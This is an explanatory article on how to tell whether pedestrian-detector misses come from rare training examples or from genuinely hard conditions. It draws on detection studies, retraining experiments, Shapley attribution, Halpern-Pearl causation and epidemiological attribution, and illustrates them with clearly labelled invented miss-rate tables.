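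A test set cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the detector misses 30% of people with umbrellas and 12% of similar people without them, either explanation could account for the difference, and more test images would only make the two percentages more precise. Rendering the same person with and without an umbrella shows that the umbrella causes misses in this detector, but not how the detector developed this weakness.

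The two causes call for different remedies. If umbrellas are merely rare in training, the developer can collect or render more of them, or give the existing ones more weight. If the image contains too little information, the developer needs a better camera, brighter headlights, a second type of sensor or a slower car. The researchers suggested more training data for body model 23 in the simulated town based on a paired gap, and the same doubt applies there.

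The cause is clear in some cases. *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) describes a segmentation network trained on simulated streets where people stood only on the pavement. When a test image showed someone on the road, the network labelled the patch of road beneath them as pavement but labelled the rest of the road correctly. Nothing made that patch harder to see, so the cause is almost certainly the lack of training images with people on the road.

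More often, a rare attribute also makes a person harder to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues link the higher miss rate for people with their legs together to such people being less common in their data. But they used that data to test the detectors. At least some of the detectors were trained on CityPersons, so for those the relevant number is how many such people appear in CityPersons. A person with legs together also has a plainer outline, which may be easier to confuse with a post.

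### A rule based on frequency

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* by comparing recall with the training data. They called a factor performance-limiting only if recall varied with the factor but not with its frequency in training. For example, if recall falls steadily with distance although all distances are equally common in the training data, a shortage of examples cannot be the reason.

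They tested 21 factors, 17 from earlier work and four of their own, on six networks. All six trained on a synthetic dataset of more than 200,000 images, and five then trained further on CityPersons. The evaluation covered only pedestrians within 50 metres, because the many distant people in the synthetic images would have made the other factors harder to assess.

For each factor, the researchers plotted recall against the factor's value, together with a histogram of how common each value was. (For properties of a whole image, such as fog, they also used the F1 score.) Nine factors passed:

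- occlusion, distance, the height of the person's box and crowdedness
- edge strength in the whole image, along the person's outline and in the background around the person
- fog and wet roads

Occlusion had the strongest effect. The researchers devised the outline measure, which records how abruptly brightness changes in a narrow band around the person. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark wall.

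If a detector misses pedestrians of a kind that was common in the training data, that can be strong evidence that a shortage of examples isn't the cause. Smajić's 2022 thesis on the same experiments, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, reports that recall fell by about 50% for people with the faintest outlines, although such people were very common in the training data. Recall also fell at the far end of the range up to 50 metres, although distances in that range were almost evenly represented.

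Failing the rule proves much less, because a value can be both rare and hard. If heavy fog appeared in only a few training images, low recall would coincide with both the fog and its rarity, and fog would fail the rule even if no amount of training could help the detector find people in it. Bayzidi and colleagues therefore advise against dismissing the rejected factors before adding training examples of the rare values and testing again.

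The evidence on occlusion is less clear than one might expect, because most people in the synthetic images were unoccluded, and recall and the number of examples both fell as occlusion increased. Smajić also reports that most of the networks were trained without anyone more than 95% hidden, and that recall on the synthetic images collapsed beyond 90%. Hiding nine tenths of a person almost certainly makes detection difficult, but these graphs alone do not show how much of the decline is due to that difficulty rather than to a shortage of examples.

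### Nine factors or sixteen

The researchers judged the graphs partly by eye, because a correlation coefficient can be low when recall rises and then falls. They accepted the outline measure despite its low coefficient. But they set no threshold for how closely recall may follow frequency.

Smajić, the study's second author, assessed the same 21 factors in the thesis, using graphs that Bayzidi had designed for the paper. Smajić accepted the nine factors from the paper and seven others, for a total of 16.

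| Factor rejected in the paper | Severity in the thesis, synthetic images | Severity in the thesis, CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how varied the pixels in the box are) | High | High |
| Width of the box relative to its height | High | High |
| Number of visible pixels | None | High |
| Person cut off by the edge of the image | Medium | Not tested |
| Brightness of the person | Low | None |
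| Time of day | Low | Not tested |
| Type of sky | Low | Not tested |

The thesis ranks entropy and box shape among the four most severe factors, yet the paper rejects both. The thesis accepts box shape even though it names a lack of training examples with unusual shapes as the main problem, which is what the rule was meant to exclude. A rule that gives such different results when the same people apply it is too vague to settle a close case.

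The rule also covers only one factor at a time, so it guards against rarity but not confounding. The networks did worst under a clear sky, which was common in training, and about 5% better under a partly cloudy one. Smajić had expected the sky to matter little and suspects that other factors correlated with it. For instance, clear skies may have coincided with a low sun. Bayzidi and colleagues point out that a single image can combine several factors, and conclude that analysts should evaluate each factor over the whole dataset. Doing so averages out chance combinations but not systematic ones, such as distance with box height or crowding with occlusion.

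Counting examples of each attribute value separately can also hide a shortage. Night scenes and occluded people may both be common in training while occluded people at night are almost absent. To check for such gaps, Hagn reduces each pedestrian's attributes to two combined scores, draws a boundary around the training pedestrians and counts the CityPersons pedestrians outside it. At one setting of the boundary, adding more simulated scenes reduced that number from 70 to 35.

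A factor's meaning also depends on its formula. The paper rejects "contrast to background", which compares how much brightness varies within the person with how much it varies behind them. Someone in a plain black coat in front of a plain white wall would score close to zero despite being easy to see, so the rejection is not evidence that clothing contrast is harmless.

### People who should be detectable

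Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, approached the problem from the other side. They estimated whether a person was visible enough to detect, and then looked for people who were visible enough but missed. The method has four steps:

1. Run a reference detector, trained on simulated streets, on other images from the same simulator, and note whom it finds.
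2. Train a small neural network, the classifier, to predict these outcomes from ten visual attributes: the position of the box (two coordinates), its width and height, distance, visible pixels, occlusion and three measures of colour contrast with the background.
3. Run the detector under test on further simulated images.
4. Keep the people whom the classifier considers detectable but the detector missed.

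The classifier has no information about age, clothing style or pose, except through their effect on the ten attributes. It reached an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers then tested two detectors of the same design, one trained on CityPersons and the other on EuroCity Persons. The simulator had about 150 human characters, and the researchers flagged a character if more than 10% of its appearances were in the final list.

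Hagn and Grau flagged 23 characters for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the EuroCity Persons detector. Both detectors often missed a man in traditional Arab clothing and people who were sitting or kneeling, especially children. Hagn and Grau attribute these misses to gaps in the training data.

The comparison between the two detectors is good evidence that training data matters, because at least eight characters were a problem only for the CityPersons detector, even though both detectors had the same design and were tested on the same images. It is weaker evidence about which training examples were lacking, since the two datasets also differ in size, cities and cameras. Other explanations remain for the characters that both detectors missed. Hagn and Grau did not count the kneeling people in either dataset, and kneeling may make a person harder to recognise in ways that the ten attributes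 do not capture.

The reference detector also had the advantage of being trained on images from the same simulator, whereas the other two were trained only on photographs. Some misses could therefore be due to the artificial look of particular characters. A general problem with simulated images would have affected all 150 characters, so it cannot explain why the detectors missed these in particular.

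In some cases the detector had drawn a box with an IoU between 0.25 and 0.5, so it had found the person but misjudged their extent. Hagn and Grau took this as a sign of an unfamiliar pose, but they also mention the detector's design as a possible cause. Many detectors start from a fixed set of box shapes, and a kneeling person or one with outstretched arms may fit none of them. In that case, neither more training images nor a better camera would help much. For one flagged character, a woman with a luggage trolley, the problem was partly the label, which included the trolley, while the CityPersons detector drew a tighter box around the woman alone.

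### Retraining as an intervention

To test directly whether an attribute's rarity causes misses, the developer trains the same network several times with different shares of that attribute in the training images. The developer keeps the total number of images constant and tests every version on the same pedestrians. The table uses invented miss rates, adjusted for distance, to show two possible outcomes for the day and night example.

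| Night share of training images | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night if rarity is the cause | Miss rate at night if difficulty is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 25.3% |

In practice, the result will often lie between the two. Rarity explains the part of the gap that disappears, while what remains once the gap levels off is due to difficulty for this network and camera. A network with a different design might reduce that remainder further.

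Adding night images can reintroduce confounding. If the new images also contain more faraway pedestrians, an improvement could come from the extra training on either distance or darkness. The developer should choose night images with the same mix of distances as the day images they replace, or render the same scenes in both lights. Results also vary by chance, because the network starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. If the miss rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.7 points, so detecting a change of 1 point requires several runs for each share.

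In a related approach, Hagn reports retraining a CityPersons detector with more weight on pedestrians whose visual attributes resembled those of people missed in simulation. The overall score improved, mainly because the detector raised far fewer false alarms, while the number of people it found rose only slightly. This fits the view that many of these people are hard to see rather than underrepresented in the training data. But the weights combined all the attributes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

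*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) comes closest to the full test for darkness. Its researchers trained two detectors on different versions of EuroCity Persons, which has far more labelled day images than night images, and measured miss rates at night.

| Training images | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 20% | 19% |
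| With synthetic night images | 16% | 18% |
| With synthetic and some real night images | 14% | 17% |
| Full set of real night images | 14% | 16% |

People in the synthetic night images have the same positions, sizes and poses as in the daytime originals. The fall from 20% to 16% for Pedestron therefore comes from the night-time appearance of the training images, not from a different mix of distances. Real night images come from other drives and may differ in distance and crowding, so the further fall to 14% is harder to interpret.

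A lack of night images accounted for at least 6 of Pedestron's 20 points, but only 3 of YOLO's 19. So the effect of rarity depends on the detector, even with the same training data. These figures are based on average miss rates at fixed numbers of false alarms per image, so part of each improvement may come from fewer false alarms.

Pedestron reached a miss rate of 14% twice, once with the full set of real night images and once with only 20% as many real images as synthetic ones. Its miss rate may have been levelling off, but a dataset with many more night images might still lower it. Darkness also doesn't account for all of the remaining 14%, because some of those people would be too small or too well hidden to detect even in daylight.

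## When can a miss not be blamed on a single attribute?

A developer who has ruled out confounding and knows the exact miss rate for every combination of attributes may still be unable to blame a miss on one attribute. Two attributes may have caused it together, or either may have been enough alone. An attribute such as "night" may also stand for several physical changes. More data of the same kind will not settle these cases.

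### Shares that add up to more than 100%

In this invented example, a developer renders the same 1,000 pedestrians in every combination of light and distance, and the detector has these miss rates:

| | Lit | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 2% | 6% |
| Far | 10% | 50% |

Lighting the far, dark scenes would lower their miss rate from 50% to 10%, removing 80% of their misses. Moving the people nearer instead would lower it to 6%, removing 88%. If the developer reported these figures as the shares of misses due to darkness and distance, they would add up to 168%.

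Both figures are correct. They overlap because the detector misses most of these people only when they are both far away and in the dark, so either change prevents the miss. The overlap is at least the amount by which the sum of the two figures exceeds 100%, so either change alone would be enough to prevent at least 68% of the misses. Making both changes would lower the miss rate to 2%, preventing 96% of the misses.

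Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite estimates that smoking accounts for 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide and alcohol for 31.8%. Three further risk factors bring the total to 115.8%, which exceeds 100% because one death can have several causes. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* points out an advantage of this overlap, which is that a case with several causes can be prevented in several ways. A developer who cannot control where pedestrians stand can still prevent most of the far, dark misses by improving the light.

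The shares attributed to different causes can overlap even when they add up to less than 100%. Among men in Taiwan, Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of deaths from oral cancer to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid (a stimulant) alone, 27.1% to the two together and 34.7% to neither. Without smoking there would be 46.8% fewer deaths, and without betel quid 45.6% fewer. These add up to 92.4%, but they both include the 27.1% of deaths attributed to the two together.

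The same four-way split works for the far, dark pedestrians:

- neither attribute: 2 points
- darkness alone: 6 − 2 = 4 points
- distance alone: 10 − 2 = 8 points
- both together: 50 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 36 points

The combination of darkness and distance accounts for 72% of the misses. The two attributes interact whether the effect of darkness is measured as a difference or a ratio, because darkness also multiplies the miss rate by more for far pedestrians (5 times) than for near ones (3 times).

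The split assumes that darkness and distance never help the detector, and that there is nobody for whom either one alone would cause a miss. Suppose instead that either alone would cause a miss for 3 of every 100 people. The four miss rates could stay the same, but darkness alone would then account for 1 point, distance alone for 5 and the need for both for 39. To find out whether there are such people, the developer has to compare the detector's results for each person across all four renderings. Lee and Wu acknowledge that such assumptions are difficult to check in their own data.

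### Sharing out the joint effect

Lee and Wu leave open how to divide the joint effect among the attributes. One option is to start with a lit scene and a nearby pedestrian, change the attributes one at a time, and assign each one the resulting rise in the miss rate.

| Order of changes | Credit for darkness | Credit for distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness first | 4 points | 44 points | 48 points |
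| Distance first | 40 points | 8 points | 48 points |
| Average | 22 points | 26 points | 48 points |

Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe the same pattern for risk factors of stroke, where the order of removal changes the credit each factor gets but not the total. They also warn that removing one factor can change another. For example, a better diet lowers blood pressure, which leaves less for a later blood-pressure treatment to achieve. Similarly, moving pedestrians nearer often reduces occlusion, so clearing away obstacles afterwards would prevent fewer misses.

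The average over all orders is the Shapley value, applied here to measured miss rates instead of a fitted model's predictions. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, proves that it always divides each joint effect equally among the attributes involved. Darkness and distance therefore each get 18 of the 36 joint points, which gives 4 + 18 = 22 for darkness and 8 + 18 = 26 for distance.

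Nothing about the detector makes it correct to divide the blame equally between darkness and distance. The table compares this detector with a second invented one, for which the effects of darkness and distance add up.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, near and lit | 2% | 2% |
| Miss rate, near and dark | 6% | 24% |
| Miss rate, far and lit | 10% | 28% |
| Miss rate, far and dark | 50% | 50% |
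| Shapley credit, darkness / distance | 22 / 26 points | 22 / 26 points |
| Far, dark misses removed by lighting | 80% | 44% |
| Far, dark misses removed by moving people nearer | 88% | 52% |

The Shapley credits are identical, but better lighting would help the first detector almost twice as much.

Other rules divide the same joint effect differently. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) treats the change as gradual and gives more credit to the attribute that the outcome responds to faster along the way. In its test case, the joint effect is one variable multiplied by the square of another, and the squared variable receives two thirds of it. If the 36 joint points grew in proportion to darkness times the square of distance, darkness would receive 4 + 12 = 16 points and distance 8 + 24 = 32. The division also depends on the starting point. If the developer starts with a far, lit scene, only the light has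 to change, and darkness receives all 40 points of the increase. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case as disagreement without error, because each answer is valid for its own starting point.

Jansma treats finding the joint effects and sharing them out as separate tasks. In a climate simulation with 14 factors, joint effects made up only 23% of the total. In the pedestrian example they make up 36 of 48 points, or 75%, and the Shapley credits don't show this. A developer should therefore report the 4, 8 and 36 points. This requires testing many combinations when there are many attributes, since ten attributes with two values each have 1,024. Jansma's method of sampling 20 random orders would need at most 182 of them, but it estimates only the credits and not the individual joint effects, which are more useful for choosing a remedy.

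### Why did the detector miss this person?

After an accident, an investigator wants to know why the detector missed a particular person. Courts often use the but-for test, under which darkness caused the miss if the detector would have found the person without it. In a simulator, the investigator can apply the test by rendering the scene again without the darkness. The detector missed all four of these invented pedestrians when they were far away in the dark.

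| Pedestrian | Far, lit | Near, dark | Near, lit | Enough for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Found | Found | Found | Only both together |
| Ben | Missed | Missed | Found | Either one |
| Cleo | Missed | Found | Found | Distance |
| Dan | Missed | Missed | Missed | Neither is needed |

The test gives the right answer for Ana, whose miss has two causes, for Cleo, whose miss is due to distance, and for Dan, whose miss has no cause among these attributes. It gives the wrong answer for Ben. The detector finds him when there is more light and the distance is shorter, but neither change is enough alone, so the test rules out both attributes.

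The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causes of a single event, that handles such cases. In the version by Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of conditions is a cause if it passes three checks:

1. The conditions and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the conditions would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while some other variables stay at the values they actually had.
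3. No smaller set of conditions passes the first two checks.

For Ben, the cause is darkness and distance together, and each is "part of a cause". The earlier 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition also let the investigator suppose, within limits, that other conditions had been different. If Ben had been near, darkness would have made the difference, because it was enough by itself to cause the miss. The same reasoning applies to distance, so under these versions each condition counts as a cause.

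The next table compares Ana and Ben. It includes a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other conditions that must change before the outcome depends on the one in question. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) credits this measure to Chockler and Halpern.

| Method | Ana (both needed) | Ben (either enough) |
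|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Each is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Each is a cause | The pair is the cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley credit | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Shapley credits cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, although one remedy is enough for Ana and Ben needs two.

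Researchers don't agree on which definition of a cause is right. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of variations and argues for returning to an older idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. On a simple reading of that idea, darkness and distance would each be a cause of Ben's miss. Halpern concedes that a definition can't be convincingly proved right, only shown to be useful. The four outcomes for each person are more informative for choosing a remedy than knowing which attributes count as causes under any definition.

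### When one cause gets in first

In Halpern's best-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is therefore not a cause under the but-for test, but it is under the 2015 definition, because the investigator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

Something similar can happen inside a detector. Suppose it discards boxes with confidence below 0.25 and then applies non-maximum suppression. In a dark crowd, it gives one person's box a confidence of 0.2 and discards it. In good light the confidence would have been 0.6, but suppression would then have removed the box as a duplicate of a neighbour's. Under the 2015 definition, darkness is the cause and crowding is not, because suppression never removed this box.

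If the developer swapped the two steps, the cause would change from darkness to crowding. Yet with standard non-maximum suppression, where a box can only remove less confident ones, the swap would not change the final output for any image. In either order, the detector finds the person only if the light improves and the neighbour moves. Which attribute is blamed therefore depends on a programming detail that does not affect the remedy.

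The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. Without variables for the two steps, the model represents this person's case and Ben's identically. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) argues more generally that one event may cause another in one causal model but not in a different one.

Checking every set of variables that could stay fixed soon becomes impractical, because the number of sets grows exponentially. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample these sets and calculate a graded score. Their method needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened, and the analyst has to choose how much weight to give each set. It can also miss a dependence that appears in only a few sets.

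### What does "night" mean?

The examples so far treat darkness as one condition. Nights differ in street lighting, headlamps and camera exposure, and these can affect the miss rate differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses 10% of far pedestrians in daylight and has the following miss rates at night.

| Kind of night | Miss rate, far pedestrians | Increase over daylight | Share of city driving at night | Share of rural driving at night |
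|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street lamps | 18% | 8 points | 60% | 20% |
| High beams only | 22% | 12 points | 10% | 20% |
| Low beams only | 50% | 40 points | 30% | 60% |

For the same detector, the average miss rate at night is 28% in the city, where night adds 18 points, and 38% on rural roads, where night adds 28 points.

Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) explains that an exposure has "no single quantitative effect" if different ways of changing it have different effects. An analyst can still estimate an average over the versions in the data, which *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) calls a version-mixed effect. According to *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019), such an average applies only where the versions occur in the same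 proportions as in the sample. The city's 18 points would therefore be the wrong figure for a rural fleet.

Some epidemiologists object to taking this too far. The standard example is obesity, since exercise and liposuction may reduce body weight equally but affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that if this difference meant obesity could not count as a cause, researchers would have to abandon a successful practice and study only interventions. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al*, add that it is unclear what makes an intervention well defined. "Low beams only" could likewise be split further by the headlamps' aim or the dirt on their lenses.

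The objection is sound for many testing decisions. Someone planning recording drives can choose between day and night but not the exact brightness of each scene, and a large gap at night is a good reason to record more at night. The average over all kinds of night is even the right quantity for deciding whether to restrict a car to daytime, provided the mix of night conditions matches the car's routes. But that average is not enough for choosing between street lamps and better headlamps.

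It is also reasonable to stop splitting an attribute into versions when they all have the same effect. *Latent variation in pathogen strain-specific effects under multiple-versions-of-treatment theory* (2026) uses the criterion that every version of an exposure would give each individual the same outcome. Detectors will rarely meet this exactly, but if clean and slightly dirty headlamps give nearly the same results in paired tests, a developer can treat them as one version.

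### Error categories

Feifel and colleagues sort the labelled pedestrians in CityPersons into five categories. If a person's own pixels fill less than 60% of their box, they use the surrounding pixels to decide whether objects, other people or both are hiding that person. They count everyone else as visible and split that group into foreground and background at a height of 190 pixels.

| Category | Meaning | Pedestrians |
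|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Visible and at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | Visible and shorter than 190 pixels | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Partly hidden by objects or the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Partly hidden by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Partly hidden by both | 130 |

The researchers set the occlusion thresholds by hand. As printed, their formulas would put every occluded person in the ambiguous category, so the formulas must contain an error.

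The categories are useful for finding dangerous misses. One of the four detector designs, MDLA-UP-34, came second on the standard CityPersons slice but last on foreground pedestrians when the researchers compared the designs at equal numbers of "ghost" detections, which are false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian. A developer who looked only at the standard slice could have chosen the wrong design.

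The rules assign every person a category from the annotations alone, before the detector runs, so the category does not identify the cause of a miss. For example, a missed person in the "crowd occlusion" category was behind other people, but the detector may have missed them because their body was hidden, because non-maximum suppression removed their detection, or because they were 60 metres away in poor light.

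Each category also mixes different circumstances. Occlusion takes priority over distance, so half-hidden people 8 and 60 metres away can both fall under environmental occlusion. The foreground limit assumes a body height of 1.7 metres, so a 1.1-metre child 18 metres away, who is about 150 pixels tall, counts as background despite being within the 22-metre braking distance.

To find out whether an attribute caused a miss, a developer has to change that attribute and check whether the detector still misses the person. As an example with invented miss counts, suppose the detector misses 91 of the 364 people in the environmental category, and would still miss 55 of those 91 with the obstacles removed. Occlusion then made the difference for the other 36, or 40% of the misses, whereas the category count alone would suggest it caused all 91.

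### Wording an attribution

A safety analyst can properly record a combination of conditions, the comparison that supports it and the range over which the comparison holds. For the first invented detector, with "lit" meaning daylight and "dark" meaning low beams only, an entry could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 3, confidence threshold 0.5 |
| Conditions | Adult 40 m away, low beams, no street lamps |
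| Comparison | The same 1,000 simulated scenes in daylight |
| Result | Miss rate of 50% instead of 10%; difference 40 points (95% interval about 37 to 43) |
| Same comparison at 15 m | 6% instead of 2%; difference 4 points (about 3 to 5) |
| Range tested | Unoccluded standing adults, dry weather, 15 m and 40 m |
| Not tested | Children, rain, other distances, real images |

This is more useful than saying that darkness causes 80% of misses. The 80% applies only to far pedestrians in the dark. If all four combinations were equally common, replacing darkness with daylight everywhere would remove 65% of all misses. The shorter statement also omits distance, which could equally be blamed for 88%, and doesn't specify what replaces the darkness. By the figures above, switching to high beams would lower the miss rate for far pedestrians only to 22%, removing 56% of their misses.

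The tested range matters because an attribute may make a difference only at some values. *Studying asphyxiation in the lab*, which examines how experiments bear on causes of death, calls for specifying both the range of the cause and the background conditions. Tests at 15 and 40 metres show that the effect of darkness grows between those distances, but not whether it grows gradually or jumps at 30 metres. Further renderings at 20, 25 and 30 metres would help show which.

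The same work distinguishes potential causation, where a factor can produce an effect, from actual causation, where it did. Simulated scenes mainly support claims about potential causation. For a real miss at 40 metres under low beams, the analyst can also estimate the probability that each factor was necessary, if the person and the street resemble the simulated ones. At least 80% of such misses would not have happened in daylight, and at least 88% would not have happened at 15 metres, so either change alone would have prevented the miss in at least 68% of cases. The analyst can therefore write that distance and low-beam lighting were probably both necessary for the miss. Naming darkness alone would leave out distance, which has the stronger evidence.
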